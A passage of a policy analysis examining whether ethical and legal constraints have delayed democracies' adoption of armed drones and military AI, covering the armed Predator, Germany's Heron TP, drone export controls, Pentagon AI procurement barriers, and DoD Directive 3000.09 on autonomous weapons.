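The other requirement came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. If an armed Predator counted as a ground-launched cruise missile, the treaty would end the project. Engineers could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft until a Defense Department committee had ruled, so they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and wired a missile to one wing. By 17 October 2000 they had done all they could without a ruling. The committee cleared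 the aircraft on 22 December, but the factory had closed for the holidays, and work resumed on 2 January 2001.

Big Safari first fired a Hellfire from a Predator on 23 January, with the aircraft chained to a mountaintop, and first fired one in flight on 16 February. The table uses Whittle's dates to break down the fifteen and a half months between Jumper's order and the first strike.

| Period | Length | What the project was waiting for |
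|---|---|---|
| 21 June to 17 October 2000 | 4 months | Engineering and money, including the ten-day stop |
| 17 October 2000 to 2 January 2001 | 2.5 months | Treaty review, then the factory holiday |
| 2 January to 31 May 2001 | 5 months | Test firings, finally from 15,000 feet |
| 1 June to 11 September 2001 | 3.5 months | Work on the missile, crew procedures and the satellite link |
| 11 September to 7 October 2001 | Just under 1 month | Deployment |

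Whittle wrote for an institute that the Air Force Association founded, and he plainly admires the Air Force's role. But his dates for the engineering work come from project records as well as interviews.

### Who would pay and who would fire

The CIA wanted the armed Predator so that it could kill Osama bin Laden. An unarmed one had apparently filmed him twice in September 2000, when no submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, describes two disputes that followed. In one, the Pentagon and the CIA each thought the other should pay if a Predator, which cost about $3 million, crashed.

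The other was about authority. George Tenet, the CIA director, wondered whether his agency should fire missiles outside the military chain of command. He was appalled when two senior colleagues said they would be happy to pull the trigger, and told them that neither they nor he had the authority. On 1 August 2001 the deputy heads of the national security departments concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator as an act of self-defense. They left their superiors to decide who would pay and who would fire, and the superiors discussed firing authority on 4 September. Paul O'Neill, the treasury secretary, was nervous about the implications of trying to kill an individual.

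Moral unease drove some of the debates, but the Commission concluded that they had "little impact" on when the aircraft was ready. Officers and engineers were still working on it. The Hellfire missile was designed to hit tanks, and when Big Safari fired it at a copy of bin Laden's house, it went through the wall and into the ground. The version the Air Force planned through mid-2001 could not hit a moving vehicle.

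The Commission's judgment needs qualifying because readiness depended partly on how many faults the government would accept. On 4 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had heard from her staff that the armed Predator was not ready, and she talked about using it in spring 2002. Ten days later, three armed Predators were in Uzbekistan. On 7 October one of them fired at a vehicle in Afghanistan, probably killing bodyguards of the Taliban leader.

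Without the treaty review, engineers might have reached the same point by late June. But officials had not settled who would fire, and that would probably have held up deployment instead, so the 2.5 months saved might have made no difference before 11 September. After the attacks, the questions officials had faced all summer no longer kept the aircraft at home. In December, Jumper, by then head of the Air Force, approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator.

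### Germany's thirteen years

*Kampfdrohnen für die Bundeswehr?* reports that in 2013 the German defense minister, Thomas de Maizière, thought he could choose a combat drone by the end of the year and ask the new parliament to approve it. He was in trouble at the time over the costly failed purchase of the Euro Hawk surveillance drone. The defense committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, held a hearing on the law and ethics of armed drones in 2014. The ministry decided to lease the Israeli Heron TP in 2016, but then had to defend its choice before the cartel office and a court in Düsseldorf. It won both cases, according to Army Recognition's *Germany to invest EUR 152 mn to arm its MALE Heron TP drones*.

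In June 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee approved leasing drones that could carry missiles (DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018)), but not the missiles themselves. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had agreed that parliament would decide on the missiles only after a detailed legal and ethical assessment.

The defense ministry held public discussions for this assessment in 2020. *Heron TP in Israel* (2022), a critical account of the debate, objects that most speakers favored armed drones. Supporters argued that the drones could protect German camps and convoys. Opponents replied that hostile acts had killed no German soldiers since 2014, so the troops did not need this protection. Social Democrats and Greens warned of an extremely thin line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick," a phrase quoted in Defense Magazine's *Killing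 with a joystick is bad* (2024).

The German constitution generally requires the Bundestag's consent before the government deploys armed forces, and BMVg (2020), the defense ministry's report on the discussions, confirms that this covers armed drones. Opponents were therefore refusing to buy a weapon that the government could not have used abroad without a further vote.

The Bundestag did not vote in 2020 on missiles for the drones. At the end of the year the defense ministry sent its request to the finance ministry, which was supposed to pass it to the committees, but Olaf Scholz, the Social Democratic finance minister, did not. After the 2021 election he became chancellor, and his coalition agreed to arm the drones under strict conditions.

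On 6 April 2022 the Bundestag's defense and budget committees approved 140 missiles, 60 of them for training, for €152.6 million. AFP reported that the ministry told them Russia's attack on Ukraine had changed the security situation. The invasion probably made the vote easier, but the coalition had already accepted armed drones. The draft terms required a separate Bundestag resolution for each area of operations, kept crews inside that area and prohibited targeted killings.

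The missiles for Germany's Heron TP drones should have arrived within two years. In July 2024 the drones were still unarmed, partly because the defense ministry had not finished the rules for using them. Ingo Gädechens, a Christian Democratic member of parliament, complained that "absolutely nothing is happening". The war in Gaza also contributed to the delay. Germany let Israel use two of its five Heron TPs in October 2023 (AFP, *Germany allows Israel to use two of its combat drones*, 2023), and Wall reports in *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP* that the German air force later blamed delays in arming the drones on the military situation in Israel.

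The Heron TP flew its first mission for Germany in April 2025, watching for sabotage in the Baltic Sea (March-Anzeiger's *Deutsche Heron-Drohne hat über Ostsee ersten Einsatz* (2025)). On 4 November 2026 the budget committee approved a supplementary purchase to arm it, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026), which describes armed use as still to come.

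Moral objections caused only part of Germany's delay. If the committee had ordered the missiles with the lease in June 2018 and delivery had taken two years, they would have arrived in mid-2020. The first drones were not due to be fit for missions until March 2021 (Forum DL21's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020)), so Germany might have had armed drones that year. Because of the objections, it ordered the missiles in 2022 and could not expect them all before 2024, a delay of about three years. The delay since 2024 has more to do with unfinished paperwork and the war in Israel. The Euro Hawk affair and the litigation explain the delay before 2018 at least as plausibly as ethics does, although the political controversy surely contributed.

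A more recent German purchase went much faster. In February 2026 the budget committee approved €536 million for the country's first attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets. AFP reported that some members objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's role in one of the two suppliers. The drones passed live-fire trials in November, with first deliveries due by the end of the year (Höller 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). They are for a German brigade in Lithuania that is meant to deter Russia. Much of the earlier opposition concerned American-style killings far from any battlefield, a worry that hardly applies to a brigade defending an ally.

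### Do democratic values favor drones?

Britain and France both bought the Reaper, a larger successor to the American Predator drone. Britain began flying it over Afghanistan in 2007 and fired its weapons the next year, while British troops were in heavy fighting. France bought Reapers in 2013 for its war against jihadists in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, but flew them unarmed. In September 2017 the defense minister, Florence Parly, announced that France would arm them and insisted that armed drones were not killer robots. France carried out its first drone strike in December 2019. French jets in the region could already attack what the drones found, so France had less need to arm the drones quickly.

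Democratic scruples can slow the adoption of drones, but Sauer and Schörnig (2012) argue in *Killer drones* that democratic values also create demand for them. Voters turn against wars of choice when their own soldiers die, so leaders want weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. Democracies also try to limit military spending in peacetime, and drones look cheaper than crewed aircraft. Finally, democracies usually accept that the law of war protects civilians, so they are attracted to a weapon that can watch a target for hours before firing a small, accurate missile.

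Sauer and Schörnig support the argument by noting that 24 of the 34 countries that held medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies. They acknowledge that democracies may simply be richer, but reply that even rich countries have to choose between weapons. The US Army, for example, canceled the Comanche, a fast stealth helicopter, in 2004 and turned to slower, less advanced drones. The count is weak evidence about arming, however, because few of the 34 countries had armed drones at the time, and later statistics that include China's customers look less favorable to the theory.

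The American case fits the theory well. Over Kosovo, NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect pilots, and political leaders were determined to avoid civilian deaths. Clouds often hid the targets. A Predator could fly below the clouds without risking a pilot, so General John Jumper suggested giving it a laser, which was the first step toward arming it with Hellfire missiles.

Germany is a harder case for the theory. Supporters of arming the Heron TP appealed to soldiers' safety, and the armed forces justified the 2022 purchase as "improving the protection of soldiers on deployments abroad" (Jennings (2022)). But the Social Democrats appealed to the same values, respect for life and law, to keep the drones unarmed. The clearest difference between Germany and the early adopters is the urgency of the fighting. Britain armed its drones while its soldiers were dying in Afghanistan,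 and the United States armed its own to hunt Osama bin Laden after al-Qaeda bombed its embassies.

The two political scientists also doubt that drones deliver what democracies want from them. They cite an estimate that a single Predator or Reaper needs as many as 170 people to operate it and process its images, and warn that leaders who expect no casualties may go to war more readily. If that is right, the moral case for adopting drones quickly is weaker than it first appears, though drones still appeal to democracies.

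### American refusals and Chinese sales

Limits on drone exports test a different part of the claim, that a democracy's restraint helps its rivals. In 1987, seven industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement without a treaty, to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its members agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, which includes the Reaper. China applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

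During the 2010s the United States turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three then bought Chinese ones, mainly the CH-4 and the Wing Loong. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 282 combat drones that China delivered to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022. The United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. In this case restraint seems to have helped a rival, since China gained customers and influence in countries friendly to the United States.

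But the regime explains less of the gap than these figures suggest. The CH-4 and the Wing Loong models carry less than 500 kilograms, so the United States could have offered comparable armed drones without breaking the regime's strictest rule. It refused for other reasons, including human rights, the security of its technology and Israel's military advantage over its neighbors. Chinese drones were also much cheaper, and China asked fewer questions about how buyers would use them. Some of the 17 countries would probably have bought them anyway.

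American refusals to export armed drones did not create China's drone industry. Sauer and Schörnig note that China copied existing designs for its first few drones and by 2010 was showing about 25 models, some of them armed. Turkey also became a major exporter after it failed to get armed drones from the United States. Its Bayraktar TB2 is light enough to avoid the strictest limit of the Missile Technology Control Regime, so Turkey could sell it widely while remaining a member.

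Countries that bought Chinese drones after the United States refused to sell them armed ones did not always get what they wanted. Jordan put its Chinese CH-4s up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. The same year, an American inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit for missions. But the Emirates used Chinese drones to strike targets in Libya and Yemen, so the refusals did not keep armed drones out of those wars and at most kept American drones out of the Emirates' strikes.

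Washington has since loosened its rules several times. President Obama allowed sales of armed drones under strict conditions in 2015, and President Trump made such sales easier in 2018. In July 2020 the Trump administration stopped almost automatically refusing exports of drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour, which include the Reaper. That November it told Congress it planned to sell the Emirates 18 Reapers for about $3 billion. The looser rule was not enough to secure the sale. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021, complaining about American conditions on the wider arms package, which included F-35 fighters. American officials had also worried about the country's use of Chinese telecommunications equipment.

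In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would treat exports of large drones like exports of crewed aircraft. By then many armies also wanted the small, cheap drones that have spread since 2022, most of which fall far below the regime's limits.

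## What holds up the purchase and fielding of military AI?

An AI system goes through about seven steps before American forces use it regularly. An office defines what it needs, Congress provides the money, and contracting officers choose a supplier. Security officials then authorize the system to run on military networks, testers find out whether it works, units train with it, and commanders decide when to use it. These steps can overlap, and some take less work for cheap systems. A lawyer must also review the system if it is a weapon, but not if it is a chatbot for office work.

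### From requirement to use

Officials write requirements so that companies know what to build and the buyer can judge what it receives. The Pentagon used to send major requirements through a joint process, which Steckler calls slow but clarifying, and abolished it in 2025. Skipping this step can cost time later. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, runs part of Project Maven. Its officials said the Defense Department first funded Maven without clear requirements, in order to get results quickly. They then found that they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and they have since written stricter terms. (GAO has been called the Government Accountability Office since 2004.)

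Congress decides what to fund. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a meeting with a House subcommittee left him feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes." Members wanted a line-by-line account of his request, which is hard for a new organization to give before it knows what will work. This scrutiny, like the spending rule that briefly stopped work on the armed Predator, has little to do with ethics.

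Contracts can take longer than either. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, partly because approval can take up to a year. The Defense Department can avoid the ordinary rules by using "other transaction" agreements. In July 2025 it used them with four leading AI companies, for up to $200 million each. Price can also stop a purchase. The Army rejected an offer of AI software for its XM30 combat vehicle because the license would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

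Kane and Chaudhry reported that security authorization can take 12 to 18 months. If it started only after a two-year contract ended, at least three years would pass before any soldier used the system, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the underlying model several times.

Federal law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. AI testing has no typical duration, and officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that universal AI tests do not yet exist because the systems vary so much. RAND, a research organization, has estimated that testing accounts for 21 percent of the cost of developing fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, but these figures are a poor guide to how much of the development time testing takes.

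The Army's course for small drones lasts three weeks, while operators of its larger drones need at least a year of training. Even a trained crew may have to wait for permission to fire. Pilots reported waiting five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits slow strikes but do not delay the purchase of the aircraft.

The whole process takes much longer for the costliest weapons, averaging more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The department also has a faster route that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. In June 2026 GAO reported that an augmented-reality headset for Army close combat was still not operational after three attempts in eight years.

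Most of these programs are ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles, so 12 years is not the normal wait for software. But some military AI, such as the XM30's targeting software, goes into such machines and cannot enter service before they do.

### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now works at the research institute GovAI, published his study of these obstacles in August 2026. It draws on his own experience and on interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. He used autonomous drones as his main case because he considers them among the hardest AI systems to adopt. The table gives an example of each of his eight barriers and shows where law or ethics is involved.

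| Barrier | Example | Law or ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | None |
| Cultural inertia | Army leaders treated drones as assistants to helicopters | None |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one drone and its munition | None |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Protests by company staff and campaigns against "killer robots" |
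| Industrial challenges | The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Limits on Chinese parts, for security reasons |
| Testing and evaluation | The MQ-8C drone needed six years of development and assessment after its first flight | Testers must trust a system to obey the law of war |
| Integration | A warship captain put off installing AI software during fighting in 2024 | None |
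| Oversight | Crews need clearance to fire | Rules of engagement, the law of war and Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons |

Law and ethics therefore account for part of three barriers, or four counting the limits on Chinese components. Most of the political barrier concerns money, jobs and disputes between Congress and the Pentagon. Ethical rules matter most in oversight, which Steckler expects to be the tightest bottleneck for armed autonomous systems. This supports the claim that ethical constraints slow democracies down. But oversight mostly affects how fast forces can use such weapons after fielding them, and he expects some human control to remain even in a major war.

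The cultural barrier can cause long delays even without any moral objection. In Iraq in 2006, Army helicopters began working with drones, and the commander of the aviation brigade involved said this raised mission success rates from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army started pairing its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, a drone that needed a long takeoff sequence and performed poorly in wind and rain. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army did not end the program until 2025. Steckler blames the delay on officers' attachment to helicopters and their reluctance to report failure. His squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing, so he knew the program well, though he may also regret his part in it.

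The study does not estimate how many months of delay each barrier causes, and because its categories overlap, the same delay could belong to several of them. Most of the dated interviews took place in October 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy and the war with Iran. Some interviewees work for companies that would benefit from looser procurement rules. The interviews are good evidence that a barrier exists, but they cannot establish which barrier determines when a project finishes.

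### Maven and Replicator

The Defense Department established Maven in 2017 to identify objects in images and video. In 2026 American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. An official at the geospatial agency said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000.

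Those nine years were not all delay, because language models like Claude did not exist in 2017 and the largest increase could not have come much earlier. Maven's managers worked faster than most of the department. They gave several companies small trial contracts before making larger purchases, and they delivered new features in 90-day cycles. Google's decision to leave after its employees protested in 2018 may have delayed the work but did not stop it.

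Faster targeting does not necessarily give a military a decisive advantage. Steckler notes that the huge number of strikes on Iran had not produced good strategic results and compares the campaign to the bombing of Vietnam. He also mentions an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 175 children and teachers and led to a formal military investigation. He does not say whether AI helped choose the target.

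Replicator is a clearer case of delay because it had a deadline. In 2023 the Biden administration promised to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the program had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason the program was held back. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, had wanted to avoid "new bureaucracy," so the program drew on money the military services already had. The services then required it to use their existing contracts, and a committee of officers from different branches chose the drones. Weak American drone manufacturing also contributed. The officials' explanation is less convincing because they have a stake in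 the program's reputation, but nothing in this account suggests that ethics or legal review slowed Replicator.

### Two drones, eight years and one

The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that finds targets for Navy ships, began as an urgent purchase. Forces asked for it in 2011, the Navy awarded a $262 million contract in 2012, and it first flew in 2013. It was cleared for operations only in 2019, eight years after the request. The six years after the first flight included both development and testing, so they do not show how long testing alone took. Accidents in 2020 still grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give the aircraft up. With shorter tests, the Navy would probably have fielded the same flawed helicopter sooner.

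LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 through a program the Pentagon created in 2022 to field new technology faster. US forces used the drone in combat against Iran in 2026. The law of war, the policy of reviewing new weapons and Directive 3000.09 all applied during that time, so none of them prevents a fast purchase.

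LUCAS had advantages that most AI systems lack. Engineers copied it from Iran's Shahed drone, which had already worked in Ukraine and the Middle East, so they did not have to invent much. It was also cheap enough for commanders to accept some failures. The LUCAS case is better evidence about buying simple drones than about buying drones that choose their own targets, which might face much longer legal and safety checks.

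### Why Ukraine approves drones faster

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about a drone failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukraine remained bound by the law of war, so most of the time saved must have come from simpler procedures and a greater willingness to take risks.

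A two-week approval makes sense for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and has a human pilot. If it crashes, the unit loses little and the manufacturer can learn from the failure. A failed fighter jet would cost far more, and a failed autonomous weapon could kill the soldiers it was supposed to protect. Ukraine has not adopted fully autonomous systems at scale, even though it is fighting for survival. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperformed the autonomous systems available.

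Approval is only part of Ukraine's advantage. Workers at one Ukrainian drone manufacturer earn about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what comparable Americans earn. Ukrainian manufacturers can also use cheap Chinese parts, which American weapons makers often cannot. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the limits on Chinese components. These limits are a legal cause of delay, but they exist to keep an adversary out of the supply chain, so repealing every ethical rule would leave them in place.

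Ukraine's experience suggests that a democracy can remove much of its peacetime delay when it has to. But unlike the United States when it launched Replicator, Ukraine had no comparable system of expensive weapons programs to protect, and it could test new drones against the enemy every day.

### Missing guidance and unfinished ethics work

Military AI programs have sometimes suffered from too little policy. In February 2022 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to issue a charter for the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by 1 June. The DoD Inspector General (2024) found that the charter was still a draft two years after the deadline. The delay was bureaucratic, as officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. They also said the lack of policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what.

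Officials who buy AI do not seem to regard ethics as a leading obstacle. For its April 2026 report, GAO studied 13 AI purchases, including four by the Defense Department, and interviewed officials at five agencies. It identified six common difficulties:

- finding technical experts
- securing rights to data and intellectual property
- working with slow contracting methods
- defining requirements
- testing systems before and after purchase
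- understanding prices

None of these is a moral objection, although testing serves safety as well as performance. The list is limited evidence about weapons, because only one of the five agencies was military and the auditors kept only difficulties that most of the agencies had raised. They would therefore have left out a legal problem that affected only weapons.

The department has an ethics program for AI, called Responsible AI. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020 and published a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, the department intended the program to speed up adoption by making people trust the systems. A defense official told Steckler that during the Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Better training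 and guidance might have persuaded him.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reported that 29 of the program's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The department had completed about 55 percent of them, although it had aimed to complete 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The main coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The responsible office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

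The program seems unlikely to be the main thing slowing adoption, because tasks that nobody has done cannot have taken up buyers' time. The department's Responsible AI toolkit, which helps staff check projects against the ethical principles, is voluntary. When GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, four said that none of their project's requirements matched the program's tenets. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was higher.

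The 35 finished tasks may still have slowed some projects, and ten projects are too few to represent the department. Missing guidance can also delay adoption by leaving people uncertain. Officials in four parts of the department said that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the council's break. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. A better-staffed ethics program might have sped up adoption in these cases.

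Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI to mean using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. This change could remove a limit that some AI companies set on their products, but it does not fill the empty posts or finish the remaining tasks.

### Testing as delay and as protection

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered staff cuts of nearly 74 percent and budget cuts of 80 percent at its operational testing office. Two former directors of the office warned that the military might get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." The effect of testing on delays will be clear only if the department publishes how long programs took before and after the cuts, and other reforms do not also change those times.

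Several older programs suggest that rushing development can delay fielding. The Army awarded the contract for its THAAD missile defense system in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but the system failed them for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The Army did not field the system until 2008. It could have fielded the missiles earlier without the tests, but they would probably have missed their targets.

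In other cases, soldiers discovered the faults themselves. The military rushed the M16 into service in Vietnam, where marines had to fight with a rifle that was highly prone to failure. In the early 2000s the Army issued body armor that it had not tested. The Switchblade, Replicator's main drone, had only limited initial testing and performed badly in Ukraine when Russian forces jammed its signals. A program that appears fast can therefore be slow to produce a weapon that troops will use.

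Delays also get troops killed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died during the years it took to deliver them. Steckler does not say that testing caused this delay, so the case is an argument for speed in general. But it shows why a commander might reasonably prefer an imperfect vehicle today to a better one in two years. The right amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure would do and on what the troops are using in the meantime.

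Testing need not come at the end of a program. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com article, describes 13 GAO recommendations for fielding weapons faster, based on practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Engineers can then fix a fault before they have built the rest of the system around it. Early testing also overlaps with other work, so it is less likely to delay fielding.

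That approach requires more testers at the start of a program, but the Pentagon has been cutting its testing staff. Federal law still requires realistic field tests, so the smaller staff must either take longer to test each weapon or test it less thoroughly.

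## Has the US rule on autonomous weapons delayed them?

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the American rule that deals most directly with weapons that choose their own targets. If ethical constraints delay military AI in the United States, the delay should be easiest to find in the weapons it covers.

### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. A missile that steers itself to a specific tank an operator has chosen is only semi-autonomous, but a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is too general to count as a target the operator has selected.

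Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before engineers begin formal development, and three must approve it again before forces field it. This review is in addition to ordinary testing and the legal weapons review. The table lists the main things the officials must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
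| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators can exercise it |
| Safety | The design limits where and how long the weapon attacks, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards against failure and hacking are in place, and someone monitors for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials have taken place, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
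| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment and not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles at all. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

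Every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself, without a person approving each shot. An officer who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar in a stretch of empty desert for the next hour could meet that standard. Steckler calls the policy "loose by design", since what counts as appropriate is largely subjective.

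The directive is therefore not a ban, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Early research needs no senior approval, and experiments and exercises do not count as fielding. The review can still delay a program at two points, and the directive sets no deadline for the officials to decide.

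### The accidents that came first

American forces had trouble with automated weapons well before 2012. Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado misidentified as an anti-radar missile, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly and even a low error rate was dangerous. The board recommended giving operators more control.

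The armed Talon robots sent to Iraq in 2007 were less automated than the Patriots, because a soldier fired the gun, but their guns reportedly moved when they should not have. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat programs, warned in 2008 that after a really bad failure it could take 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again. By some later accounts, the unwanted movements happened in tests before the robots reached Iraq, which would mean that distrust of the robots outlasted the fault.

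The directive cannot explain either case, because it did not exist yet. The accidents may help explain the directive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its stated aim in 2012 was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which is what happened to the Tornado. Some of the caution that critics blame on the rule would probably exist without it, because commanders do not want weapons that fire on their own side.

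The Army kept the Patriot despite its accidents because few other weapons could stop a ballistic missile, and it tried to improve how crews supervised the system. The Talons were easier to give up because soldiers had other ways to bring a machine gun to a fight. The directive now exempts operator-supervised defenses like the Patriot from senior review, even though this type of weapon had the deadliest accidents. It still requires testing and training for them.

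### How many weapons has the review delayed?

The best evidence about the directive's first six years is a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The officials who sign the reviews had therefore not rejected or delayed any weapon.

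Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the department had waived the review. Either way, the review itself took no time.

The directive may also have limited what some weapons do, which a count of reviews would miss. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that forces have fielded some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous ones, purely as a matter of policy. A program manager who wants to avoid collecting three signatures twice has a reason to keep an operator in charge of choosing targets. Such a weapon arrives on time but does less than it could, which matters most when an enemy jams the operator's radio link.

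Since 2023 the department has been less open. That August an official told DefenseScoop that the revised process had begun but that the details were classified, and in September a spokesperson refused to discuss any particular weapon. In November Bajak (2023) asked whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under assessment and got no answer, as he reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

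There is no public record of how many systems officials have reviewed since 2019, how long the reviews took or whether officials refused any. A company would have reason to complain to Congress or the press if officials rejected its weapon, so the lack of a well-known refusal is evidence that refusals are rare. The evidence is mild because the company might be unable to discuss a classified program.

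### Officers who thought it was a ban

A rule can also cause delay if people think it is stricter than it is. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that Pelini was "simply wrong".

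The mistake mattered because officers who write requirements, like Pelini, decide what the military asks companies to build, and a swarm of drones may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Since 2012 the directive had exempted some operator-supervised defenses of bases from senior review, so his office might not have needed the signatures at all. But the quotation does not show that any defense arrived late, and problems with sensors, funding or testing could have delayed the same systems anyway.

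Campaigners against autonomous weapons had made a similar mistake. According to Lawfare, Human Rights Watch described the 2012 directive as the world's first "moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons. So officers who followed the public debate could have heard from the Pentagon's critics, too, that it had banned these weapons.

The 2023 revision was partly an attempt to correct such misreadings. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told Defense One (2023) that officials wanted to make clear that the list covered exemptions from senior review, not what the military could or could not do. The revision also tied AI weapons to the ethical principles the department had adopted in 2020. It made the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs a reviewer in place of the chairman, who had that role under the old version (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

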